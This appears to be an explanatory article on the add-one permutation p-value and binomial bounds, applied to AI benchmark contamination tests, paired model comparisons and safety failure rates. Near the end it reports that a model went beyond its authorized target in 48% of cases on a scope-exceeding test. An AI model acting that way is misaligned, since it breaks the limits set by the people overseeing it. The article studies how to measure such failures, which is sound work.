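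### Drawing with or without replacement

Most programs draw each shuffle independently, so they can draw the same one twice or reproduce the real arrangement. For ten plants in two groups of five, each of the 252 groupings is equally likely at every draw, and 100 draws have about a 33% chance of including the real grouping. Whenever the real grouping is drawn, it counts towards b because its test statistic equals the observed one. This makes b = 0 rarer than the add-one formula implies, so the formula gives a p-value that is slightly too high.

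Phipson and Smyth derive the exact value for this case. If there are N equally likely groupings with no ties between them, the real one is equally likely to have any rank k from 1 to N under the null hypothesis. Given its rank, each shuffle has a chance k/N of doing at least as well. The exact p-value averages over the ranks:

p = (1/N) × Σ F(b; m, k/N), for k from 1 to N

Here F(b; m, k/N) is the probability of at most b successes in m independent draws that each succeed with probability k/N. This is the earlier average over the tail probability u, with N separate steps in place of a continuous range. For two groups of five, a one-sided test and m = 100, Phipson and Smyth's calculations give these values:

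| Extreme shuffles (b) | Raw proportion | Exact p-value | Add-one formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.80% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.78% | 1.98% |
| 4 | 4% | 4.75% | 4.95% |
| 5 | 5% | 5.74% | 5.94% |

With b = 0, the exact value is 0.0080 and the add-one formula gives 0.0099, which is 23% higher. The choice between them doesn't change any decision at the 5% or 1% level here, but it could after a correction for many tests. The gap shrinks as the number of possible groupings grows, and it is negligible with twenty plants in each group. Phipson and Smyth provide the exact calculation in the permp function of the R package statmod.

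Drawing without replacement makes the add-one formula exact, provided that there are no ties and the analyst excludes the real grouping from the draw. Phipson and Smyth prefer this approach because it gives more power for the same m, but they found it surprisingly difficult to program and had never seen it in the genomics literature. The program has to exclude repeated groupings, not just repeated orderings. Each grouping of the ten plants corresponds to 14,400 orderings, so a program that excludes only repeated orderings will repeat groupings almost as often as one that draws with replacement. Since there are only 252 groupings, the gardener would do better to check them all.

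### Conditions for a valid add-one p-value

An analyst who reports (b+1)/(m+1) should be able to confirm three things:

1. **Exchangeable data.** If the null hypothesis is true, the shuffles in use leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged. If only plants on the same bench are comparable, the shuffles stay within benches.
2. **A draw rule fixed in advance.** The analyst chooses the eligible permutations, their probabilities and the number of draws before seeing any results, and does not stop early because b looks promising. Either the eligible permutations form a group and are equally likely, or the analyst uses σ₀.
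3. **Suitable draws.** Given the data, the analyst draws the permutations independently or without replacement.

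## AI evaluation questions that are permutation tests

A tester can investigate some questions about AI models by ranking the real result among results from random rearrangements of the data. Examples include whether a developer trained a model on a particular benchmark and whether one model fails more often than another on the same prompts. The add-one formula applies unchanged to both, as long as the data are exchangeable and the tester draws the shuffles properly.

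### Test-set contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data, and the model may then score well from memory. Developers often keep their training data secret, so outsiders need a test that uses only the model.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of a benchmark's questions to test whether a language model was trained on them. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to text in its training data. If that data included the benchmark file, the model should assign a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a random order.

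The tester computes the probability that the model assigns to the whole text of the benchmark with its questions in the published order. The tester then shuffles the questions m times and counts the number of shuffles, b, that the model gives at least as high a probability. The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the benchmark. If that is true and the questions are exchangeable, the published order is one more random order, and (b+1)/(m+1) is a valid p-value.

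To see whether the test could find real contamination, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. They shuffled each set to make it exchangeable, then put between 1 and 100 copies of it into the training data. The planted text was about 0.1% of the total.

| Copies in training data | Test sets | p-value, permutation test | p-value, sharded test |
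|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 to 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.0099 for all three | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less |
| 50 | 3 | 0.0099 for all three | too small for the computer to tell from 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0099 | too small for the computer to tell from 0 |

Both tests found every set with at least ten copies and missed all three with one copy. In a second experiment with 1, 2, 4 or 7 copies, the sharded test first detected some sets at two copies, and Oren and colleagues put the threshold at about four.

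The permutation test's seven detections all have a p-value of 1/101, the lowest the formula can give with 100 shuffles. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests at the 5% level requires a p-value of 0.5% or less, so none of the seven would pass, even the set with 100 copies. More shuffles would lower the minimum, but the model has to process the whole benchmark again for each one, and reaching 2 × 10⁻¹¹ would take tens of billions of shuffles.

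The sharded test can give a p-value far below the floor of 1/(m+1). It cuts the benchmark into 50 blocks of neighbouring questions and shuffles the questions within each block. For each block, it records how far the log-likelihood of the published order exceeds the average for the shuffles. It then uses a t-test to check whether the average of the 50 differences is nonzero. The p-value depends on how large and consistent the differences are, not on a count of shuffles.

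However, the guarantee is only asymptotic, so the false-alarm rate approaches the intended level as the sample grows but may differ from it in any actual sample. The proof also assumes that the questions are independent draws, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. With only 50 differences, a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ depends on the extreme tail of an approximation, so it is safer to read it as "very small" than as an exact probability.

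Oren and colleagues then used the sharded test to audit four public models (LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL) on eight benchmarks. Excluding MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the only small p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of science questions. The audit produced 31 p-values, so the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.0016, and the Mistral result is only just below it. They also warn against treating this result as proof. Based on their tests with planted test sets, they judge that the models are unlikely to have seen most of the benchmarks more than 2 to 10 times.

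### Benchmarks sorted by topic

Suppose a benchmark lists 500 law questions followed by 500 medical ones. After a few law questions, a model will assign a higher probability to legal vocabulary, and so to another law question than to a medical one. The sorted order keeps nearly every question next to others on its topic, while a shuffle mixes them. Even a model that had never seen the benchmark would therefore give the sorted order a higher likelihood than almost any shuffle. The count b would be zero and the p-value would be 1/(m+1), so drawing more shuffles would make the false positive look more convincing. Numbered questions, or duplicates placed side by side, can cause the same problem.

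Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 files because their contamination test flagged them for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers. Neither model could have seen the files. The remaining files gave combined p-values of 0.014 for LLaMA2 and 0.011 for Mistral. Because the filter was a rule of thumb, these p-values no longer count as proof of contamination.

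*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) reports a similar false alarm with PathVQA, a benchmark whose questions about pathology images are grouped by slide. With 10,000 shuffles, the p-value for LLaVA-OneVision was 0.0020. But it was 0.0016 for BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model with no documented medical training, so Xu and colleagues attributed the signal to the grouping. Putting the questions in an arbitrary new order removed the signal for both models, but this doesn't show whether memorization or grouping caused it, because reordering removes both the original order and the grouping.

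A second control model, InstructBLIP, got a p-value of 1.000 on PathVQA. If Xu and colleagues had used only that control, the false alarm would have looked like real contamination. A high p-value from one control is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark's order does not cause false alarms.

Xu and colleagues' strongest finding was on another benchmark, OmniMedVQA, where five models got p-values of 0.0028 or less and BLIP-2 got 1.000. They count BLIP-2 as clean, but if the published order were exchangeable, a p-value that rounds to 1.000 would occur only about once in 2,000 tests. BLIP-2 gave the published order a lower likelihood than almost every shuffle, so this order probably has some structure, and the five small p-values are weaker evidence of contamination than they seem.

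### Randomising before release

Benchmark authors can guarantee exchangeability by shuffling the questions before publishing them, and Oren and colleagues ask them to do so and to say that they have. Shuffling doesn't help if training breaks up the order. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) criticises the test for assuming that the model processes large parts of the benchmark together, within one context window (the text a model can take in at once).

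Rastogi and colleagues instead randomise the wording. A language model rewrites each question several times, and each version carries a hidden statistical pattern generated from a different random key. The benchmark's author publishes one version and keeps the others private. A model that never trained on the public version should not tend to assign it a higher probability than the private ones. Rastogi and colleagues put one copy of each of four benchmarks in the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model and got p-values of 0.0007 or less for all four. Their method also relies on a t-test, and it doesn't work for benchmarks that are already public.

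*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rank test for whether a model trained on a web page. The publisher picks one of N random strings, hides it in the page, and later ranks all N by the likelihood the model assigns them. If the model never trained on the page, the chosen string has at most a k/N chance of ranking in the top k. This bound is the add-one formula with k = b+1 and N = m+1.

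Choosing which text to publish at random is not quite enough, because publishing it can change the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" over "Leo Osborne" at random. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from the training data, the model would still assign the published name a higher probability, because many other web pages mention Harry Potter. A meaningless string that nobody quotes avoids this problem.

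Developers usually shuffle their training data, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether one model derives from another. Models memorize later training examples better, so the test checks whether the suspect model's likelihoods rise along the original model's training order. If the suspect model was trained independently, its likelihoods should be no more related to the real order than to a random reshuffle. The paper calculates the p-value from a formula for the null distribution instead of drawing reshuffles, so the add-one floor doesn't apply. Among more than 40 derived models, the p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six.

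Without randomisation, an auditor often has to compare the benchmark with similar questions that the model has not seen. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three recent detection methods on 25 models, and the methods were correct in only 201 of 335 cases. One method raised false alarms when the comparison questions differed from the benchmark in other ways, which is again a failure of exchangeability. Another usually missed contamination because benchmarks are so small.

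A large p-value may also mean only that the test had little power. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, recommend measuring a test's power on questions whose contamination status is known before using it in an audit. Their audit uses 199 permutations and the add-one formula. They first chose sample sizes with a standard approximation, but those sizes proved unreliable in all nine settings they checked, and simulating the actual test worked better.

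### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Suppose a tester gives models A and B the same 300 prompts. On 290 of them, both models pass or both fail. On the other ten, A alone fails nine and B alone fails one. Under the null hypothesis, the labels "A" and "B" are exchangeable on each prompt, so the two models' results were equally likely to be the other way round.

There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to swap or keep the labels on the ten prompts. One of them gives A all ten failures and ten give A exactly nine, so 11 are at least as extreme as the real result. The one-sided p-value is 11/1,024, or 0.011, the same as for nine heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. If the tester would have cared equally about a result against B, the p-value doubles to 0.021.

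The other 290 prompts don't affect the p-value, because swapping two identical results changes nothing. This pass/fail version is McNemar's exact test, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare a Yiddish language model with a Llama model. In the 9-to-1 example, A's failure rate is 2.7 percentage points higher than B's. If the tester had used 20 prompts and found the same split, the gap would be 40 points and the p-value would still be 0.011.

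A program can approximate the full count with random swaps. It swaps the labels on each prompt with probability 1/2, then counts A's failures. About 11 of 999 repetitions will give A nine or more failures. If exactly 11 do, the add-one formula gives 12/1,000, or 0.012. Another random seed could easily give 0.009 or 0.015.

The exact answer is easy to calculate here, so random swaps aren't needed. They are useful when the scores are graded, say from 0 to 10 for harmfulness, and there are too many patterns to check. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, checks every pattern for up to 12 prompts. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) does so for up to 20 tasks. For 36 tasks, which have 69 billion patterns, it draws 100,000 at random and counts the real pattern among them.

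*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) also uses 100,000 random patterns but reports the raw proportion. Omitting the add-one correction changes the p-value by at most 0.00001, so it matters only when b is close to zero.

In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) apply a label-swap test to seven models on 136 software deployment tasks. They swap the labels for whole families of tasks at once, because similar tasks tend to have similar outcomes. The 14 families allow only 16,384 possible swaps. Gemini-3.6-Flash completed the most tasks, 75.0%. Its lead over the smaller Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite has a p-value of 0.0015, or about 24 of the 16,384 swaps. Its lead over Claude-Sonnet-5, which came second with 72.8%, has a p-value of 0.59, so the data give no good reason to rank one above the other.

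### Twenty harm categories

Testers often want to compare models separately on fraud, weapons, self-harm and other categories. With 20 categories and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.25%, or 1/400, in each category. The smallest possible p-value with m sampled permutations is 1/(m+1), so each category needs at least 399 permutations.

At 399, a category passes only if b = 0. Suppose that a full enumeration would give a p-value of 0.1% for some category, well below the threshold. Random permutations could still miss it:

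| Permutations | Largest b that passes | Chance that the category passes |
|---|---|---|
| 398 | none | 0% |
| 399 | 0 | 67% |
| 799 | 1 | 81% |
| 1,999 | 4 | 95% |
| 3,999 | 9 | 99% |

Testers comparing models have little reason to stop at 399 permutations, because each one only rearranges scores they already have. In a contamination test, each permutation requires running the model on the whole benchmark again. Xu and colleagues tested 27 combinations of model and benchmark at an overall significance level of 1%, so they needed p-values below about 0.00037. With 10,000 shuffles, their lowest possible p-value was 0.0001, and they reported results that reached it as "≤ 10⁻⁴".

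Tests with p-values at the floor can differ greatly in the strength of their evidence. Chandrahas compares nine models on MMLU and corrects for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Five of the eight gaps between neighbouring models on the leaderboard are significant. These five gaps range from 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points but have the same corrected p-value, 0.0036. That is 36 times 0.0001, so it probably reflects a floor of about 1/10,000 rather than equally strong evidence.

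The number of prompts also limits how small the p-value can be. If two models disagree on n pass/fail prompts, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/2ⁿ, however many permutations the tester draws. Eight disagreements give at best 1/256, or 0.39%, which fails the 0.25% threshold. Nine give 0.20%, but only if all nine favor the same model, and the 9-to-1 split above would fail. If the models disagree on 3% of prompts, a tester needs about 300 prompts in each category to expect nine disagreements, or 6,000 in total.

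## What the formula says about a model's failure rate

A tester who finds b failures in m trials can compute (b+1)/(m+1), as a geneticist does. But the proof that the geneticist's number is a valid p-value relies on facts about shuffles, some of which have no counterpart in an evaluation.

| Part of the calculation | Permutation test | Failure count |
|---|---|---|
| m | Random shuffles | Trials |
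| b | Shuffles at least as extreme as the real result | Failures |
| Result to rank | The real arrangement | None |
| Unknown probability | Tail probability u | Failure rate θ |
| Distribution of that probability | Uniform, if the null hypothesis is true | None; θ is a fixed number |
| Meaning of a small b | Evidence against the null hypothesis | Evidence of a low failure rate |

The tail probability u is uniform because, when the null hypothesis is true, the real arrangement is one more random arrangement. A model's failure rate doesn't come from a random draw like this. Developers train models to fail less often and usually release the version that did best, so there is no reason to think a failure rate of 90% is as likely as one near zero.

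The formula depends on averaging over a uniform u, which makes every count from 0 to m equally likely. If failure rates were uniform too, a tester running 300 trials would be as likely to see 300 failures as none, and a clean run, with no failures, would happen once in 301 evaluations. For a model that fails once in 10,000 trials, a clean run of 300 happens 97% of the time. Its probability is 1/301 only if the failure rate θ is about 1.9%.

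### A p-value for the next trial

The formula does give a valid p-value if the tester has one more trial to rank against the others. Suppose a bank tests its support chatbot on 300 prompts and finds no failures, but the chatbot's answer to the first customer breaks the rules. The bank might wonder whether this customer's message was the same kind of input as the test prompts. The null hypothesis is that it was, so that the 300 tests and the new trial are exchangeable.

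Statisticians call the p-value for this hypothesis a conformal p-value. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, use it to decide whether a new observation is unusual compared with a reference sample of normal ones. Each observation gets a score, and a larger score means that the observation looks stranger. The p-value is

p = (number of reference scores at least as large as the new score + 1) / (m + 1)

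In pass/fail trials, a failure scores 1 and a pass scores 0. If the new trial fails, the b failures among the m reference trials have equal scores, so its p-value is (b+1)/(m+1). If it passes, all m reference scores are at least as large, so its p-value is 1.

This p-value is valid by the same ranking argument as in a permutation test, with the new trial in place of the real arrangement.

The bank's p-value is 1/301, or 0.33%, which is fairly strong evidence that Monday's first trial differed from the tests. Perhaps the customer wrote in Spanish and the test prompts were all in English, the developer updated the model over the weekend, or a stricter judge scored the answer. The p-value doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

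For independent trials, the p-value of 1/301 (about 0.33%) slightly understates the evidence. If each trial fails with probability θ, the chance that 300 trials pass and the next one fails is θ(1−θ)^300, which is at most 0.12% for any θ. The chance rises to the full 1/301 if instead a pool of 301 prompts contains exactly one bad prompt and the tester runs them all in random order.

Before the first trial, the chance of seeing 300 passes and then a failure is at most 1 in 301. The bank can't conclude from 300 clean trials that the next one has at most a 1 in 301 chance of failing. If the true failure rate is 1% and the trials are independent, the next trial has a 1% chance of failing however the first 300 went.

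### Failures picked out of live traffic

The guarantee covers a trial that the tester chose without knowing its result. It would cover the first query on Monday, for example, but not the first failure on Monday.

Suppose the chatbot fails on 0.1% of queries, both in testing and in live use, so the null hypothesis is true. About 74% of testers who run 300 independent trials will see no failures. If the chatbot then answers 10,000 live queries, almost every tester can find a failure among them. A tester who saw no failures in the trials can pick out a live failure, apply the formula and report a p-value of 0.33%. Nearly three quarters of all testers could do this, whereas a valid p-value would be that small at most 0.33% of the time.

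A tester who searches the live queries for a failure has in effect run 10,000 tests and reported the smallest p-value. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that false alarms accumulate this way in any monitoring system that screens many observations.

A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 queries at the 5% level requires a p-value of at most 1/200,000. The bank would need at least 199,999 reference trials before any single live failure could pass. (The 10,000 p-values would also depend on one another, because they share a reference sample.)

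The bank would do better to compare all the live results with all the test results. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 live queries failed and none of the 300 tests did. If the bank shuffles the labels "test" and "live" among the 10,300 trials, all ten failures land in the live group about 74% of the time. This makes the one-sided p-value about 0.74, so the live failures give no reason to think live queries are harder than the tests.

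### The formula as an estimate

More often, the tester has no particular new trial in mind and wants to know θ. The formula then has the same upward bias as it has for a fixed tail probability, with θ in place of u:

bias = (1−θ)/(m+1)

With 300 trials, the bias is never more than a third of a percentage point. Whether that matters depends on the size of θ.

| True failure rate | Average of the add-one formula, m = 300 | Average divided by truth |
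|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.30% | 1.03 |
| 1% | 1.33% | 1.33 |
| 0.1% | 0.43% | 4.3 |
| 0.01% | 0.34% | 34 |

For a model that fails once in ten trials, the difference between the formula's average result and the true failure rate is negligible. For a model that fails once in 10,000, the average is 34 times the true rate, and nearly all of the excess comes from the added one. To bring the average within 10% of the true rate, the tester needs enough trials to expect about ten failures, which is about 100,000 trials at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Rare failures pose the same difficulty for every method.

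The raw proportion also has a smaller average squared error than the add-one formula whenever θ is below about one third, which should cover most safety tests. With a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and 300 trials, the root-mean-square error is 0.06 percentage points for the raw proportion and 0.34 for the add-one formula.

That comparison makes the raw proportion look better than it is, though. In this example the proportion is zero 97% of the time, which a reader could easily take to mean that the model never fails. The add-one formula avoids the zero by giving a number that mostly reflects how many trials the tester ran. A tester who finds no failures in 300 trials reports 0.33% whether the true rate is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

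Phipson and Smyth explain that the bias in a permutation test is just large enough to give the right false-alarm rate, but a tester estimating θ has no false-alarm rate to correct. If the tester wants to overestimate θ, it is better to choose how often the estimate should be too high.

### An upper bound with 63% confidence

The Clopper–Pearson bound makes that choice explicit. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate θ at which the probability of seeing b or fewer failures is exactly 5%. At any higher failure rate, that probability would be lower.

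The bound is closely related to the add-one formula through the Beta distribution, a family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. Beta(a, c) has mean a/(a+c) and becomes narrower as a and c grow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the Clopper–Pearson limits as quantiles of Beta distributions. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the 95% quantile of Beta(b+1, m−b), the value with 95% of the distribution below it. The mean of the same distribution is (b+1)/(m+1), which is the add-one formula.

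So the add-one formula is itself a Clopper–Pearson bound, but at a much lower confidence level. After a clean run, the bound at confidence level c is 1 − (1−c)^(1/m). Setting this equal to 1/(m+1) and solving gives

c = 1 − (m/(m+1))^m

For large m this is close to 1 − 1/e, or 63%. With 300 trials, the level is 63% at b = 0, 59% at b = 1, 55% at b = 5 and about 53% at b = 20. The level falls because the Beta distribution has a long upper tail when b is small, which pulls the mean above the median. As b grows, the distribution becomes more symmetrical and the mean approaches the median, where the level would be 50%.

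A 63% bound is a poor basis for a safety decision. Suppose a developer wants to release only models that fail less than 1% of the time, and approves any model whose add-one figure is below 1%. With 300 trials, the developer would approve any model with up to two failures. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass 42% of the time, and one that fails 2% of the time would pass 6% of the time. If the developer used the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound instead, only a model with no failures in the 300 trials would pass, and the model with a 1% failure rate would do so 4.9% of the time.

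The add-one formula has no bias in a related case. Suppose a judge scores each answer for harmfulness on a scale so fine that no two answers tie, and the tester sets an alarm at the highest of the 300 scores. The share of future answers from the same source that will score above the alarm depends on which 300 prompts the tester drew.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) restates an earlier result that gives the distribution of this share over repeated samples, which here is Beta(1, 300). The share therefore averages exactly 1/301, is below 1/301 in 63% of samples, and exceeds 1% in 4.9%. If the tester sets the alarm at the (b+1)th highest score instead, the distribution is Beta(b+1, m−b), the same one as before.

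With the alarm, the tester fixes the number of reference scores above the threshold, and the rate varies from sample to sample because the threshold does. With a failure rule written in advance, θ is fixed and b varies, so the add-one formula is biased again.

Bates and colleagues use this result to show that a conformal p-value is valid only on average over reference samples. If a tester's 300 prompts all happen to produce mild answers, the alarm threshold will be too low, and ordinary answers will set off the alarm too often for as long as the tester uses that sample.

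### Other formulas for the same count

Several other formulas give a nonzero answer when b is zero. Some come from Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior distribution for θ (what the analyst believes before the test) and updates it with the data. If the prior is uniform, as in the method Bowyer and colleagues recommend, the updated distribution is Beta(b+1, m−b+1). Its mean is (b+1)/(m+2), known as Laplace's rule of succession.

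Laplace's rule adds one failure and one pass to the observed counts. The Jeffreys prior adds half a failure and half a pass, which gives a Beta(b+½, m−b+½) posterior with mean (b+½)/(m+1). The add-one formula adds one failure and no pass, which corresponds to a Beta(1, 0) prior. This prior is so concentrated near θ = 1 that it isn't a proper probability distribution. Bowyer and colleagues, discussing tests that compare two models, describe it as assuming the most extreme case. When θ is a failure rate, the extreme case is a model that always fails.

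Wilson's method gives an interval instead of a single estimate. It treats the count as approximately normal (bell-shaped) and keeps every θ for which the observed proportion is within z standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a sampling error. The upper end is

(b + z²/2 + z√(b(m−b)/m + z²/4)) / (m + z²)

with z = 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. The important detail is that Wilson calculates the standard error from each candidate θ, not from b/m. A clean run therefore doesn't make the standard error zero.

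The rule of three (3/m when b = 0) works because (1−θ)^m is close to e^(−mθ) when θ is small, and e^(−3) is nearly 5%.

The table compares all of these for 300 trials. The upper bounds are one-sided, at a stated level of 95%.

| Formula | Kind | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw proportion | Estimate | 0% | 0.33% | 1.67% |
| Jeffreys mean | Estimate | 0.17% | 0.50% | 1.83% |
| Laplace's rule | Estimate | 0.33% | 0.66% | 1.99% |
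| Add-one formula | Estimate | 0.33% | 0.66% | 1.99% |
| Jeffreys | Upper bound | 0.64% | 1.30% | 3.25% |
| Wilson | Upper bound | 0.89% | 1.48% | 3.38% |
| Clopper–Pearson | Upper bound | 0.99% | 1.57% | 3.47% |
| Rule of three | Upper bound | 1.00% | n/a | n/a |

With 300 trials, Laplace's rule and the add-one formula agree to two decimal places, because the one imaginary pass that Laplace's rule adds hardly changes the result. With ten trials and no failures, they give 8.3% and 9.1%. The choice between an estimate and a bound matters much more. With 300 trials, the Clopper–Pearson bound is three times the add-one figure at b = 0 and 1.7 times at b = 5.

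The upper bounds differ less, but they don't all give 95% confidence after a clean run. If the true failure rate is 0.7%, a tester will see 300 clean trials about 12% of the time and report a Jeffreys bound of 0.64%, which is too low. Wilson's bound comes closer to 95% confidence. It is too low 6.6% of the time when the true rate is 0.9%. The Clopper–Pearson bound is too low at most 5% of the time for every θ.

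Testers should also check whether their software gives a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval. The Python code in Bowyer and colleagues' paper produces two-sided intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For 0 failures in 300 trials, the upper end of the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is 1.22%, compared with 0.99% for the one-sided bound. Both are correct upper bounds, but the first has 97.5% confidence and the second has 95%.

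### Two simulation studies

Researchers usually compare such methods by simulating evaluations in which the true rate is known and measuring the share of intervals that contain it, called the method's coverage. A 95% interval should have coverage of at least 95%.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the interval that most AI evaluations use when they report any uncertainty. This interval is the raw proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and it relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations, and they repeated the experiment five times.

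With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's intervals and the Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior had coverage close to their stated levels even in small samples. The Clopper–Pearson intervals contained the true accuracy more often than their stated level, so Bowyer and colleagues consider them too wide and recommend one of the other two.

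The standard interval is at its worst when a test finds no failures. If b is zero, the estimated standard error is also zero, so the interval has no width. It gives a failure rate of exactly 0%, as the raw proportion does, while appearing to account for sampling error.

The experiment is less informative about safety testing than about ordinary benchmarks, because only about one in a hundred of its true rates would be below 1%. Drawing the true rates uniformly also favours the Bayesian method, since an interval based on a uniform prior then has exactly 95% coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and found that the Bayesian intervals became too wide in small samples when the prior didn't match the distribution of true rates.

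For rare failures the mismatch can be extreme. After 100 trials without a failure, the two-sided Bayesian interval runs from 0.025% to 3.6%. A true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, is below this interval. Any failure would only move the interval up, so the coverage at that rate is zero. This error is on the cautious side and disappears if the tester reports only the upper end, but it shows that an average over uniform rates is a poor guide to coverage for a model that almost never fails.

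*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) fixes the true rates instead of using the uniform average. The paper introduces evalstats, a software package that chooses statistical methods for small evaluations. To set the package's defaults for pass/fail data, Arawjo used 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%, simulated 2,000 samples for each combination of rate and sample size, and reported the coverage of two-sided 95% intervals for samples of 15 to 100.

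| Method | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst combination | Average width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard interval | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 |

The standard interval does much worse here than in the experiment by Bowyer and colleagues, mainly because many of the 12 rates are near 0% or 100% and the samples are often small. At 100 trials its coverage is 91.3%, close to the 92.5% in their experiment. It fails so badly in the worst combination because a small sample from a model that nearly always passes usually contains no failures, which gives the interval zero width.

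Arawjo also drew small random samples from the results of real models on large benchmarks, treating the score on the full benchmark as the true score. Average coverage was 90.6% for the standard interval, 95.8% for Wilson, 95.6% for Jeffreys and 97.5% for Clopper–Pearson. The package uses Wilson's interval by default. Jeffreys did about as well, but Arawjo preferred a non-Bayesian method for consistency with the rest of the package.

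Wilson's interval is a sensible default for someone who reports scores on many benchmarks and wants the intervals to be right about 95% of the time overall. I think the Clopper–Pearson bound is better for a claim that one model rarely fails, because the other bounds can be right less often than stated when the failure rate is near zero. Their accuracy averaged over other failure rates doesn't help someone relying on that claim. The Clopper–Pearson interval is wider, though, by about 10% compared with Wilson's in Arawjo's simulations.

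Neither study tested the add-one formula as an upper bound, but no simulation is needed because its confidence level follows directly from the Beta distribution.

### A published rate of 0%

A result from 2026 shows how much the upper bound depends on the number of trials. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra described a test of whether a model would go beyond its intended scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

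An observed failure rate of 0% can have very different upper bounds, depending on the number of cases tested. The table gives the add-one figure and the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound for four sample sizes, assuming independent trials and no failures.

| Cases | Add-one formula | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 2.95% |
| 500 | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% |

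Even 25 cases would be enough to show a real improvement. A model with a 48% failure rate would pass all 25 independent cases less than once in ten million attempts. But passing all 25 wouldn't rule out a failure rate of 10%, which would be alarming in a model that people leave to work unsupervised.

Rounding adds a little more uncertainty. With 500 cases, two failures would be 0.4%, which also rounds to 0%. The upper bound would be 1.25%, about twice the bound for a run with no failures. A reader needs both b and m to tell these results apart.

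## Failure rates too small for the sample to show

After a run with no failures, the add-one formula gives 1/(m+1), which depends only on the number of samples, m. The value is the same whatever the model's true failure rate, so it doesn't measure the model's safety.

Suppose a tester runs 300 trials before launch, and customers then run 30,000 more from the same source. If exactly one of the 30,300 trials fails and the trials are exchangeable, the failure is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that the tester sees it is 300/30,300, or just under 1%. Even if 100 trials fail, the chance that the tester sees none of them is about 37%. If only one trial fails, the tester would need to run as many trials as the customers do to have an even chance of seeing it.

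### What a clean run can tell apart

Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company that might gain if developers trusted public benchmarks less. But the formulas are short enough that anyone can check the numbers with a calculator.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or 0.57% (about 1 in 174). This is useful evidence against a 1% failure rate, because a model with that rate would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time.

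The same clean run is very weak evidence about lower rates. The chance of a clean run of 520 is 59.4% if the failure rate is 0.1% and 77.1% if it is 0.05%. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.77, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 44%. A developer who claims to have halved a failure rate of 0.1% can't support the claim with 520 clean trials.

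Kaur calculates how many trials would be enough under two standards. Under the first, a model with the stated failure rate must have less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. Under the second, passing every trial must multiply the odds that the model's failure rate is half the stated rate, rather than the stated rate itself, by ten.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 520 trials | Trials for a false all-clear below 5% | Trials for a tenfold shift |
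|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

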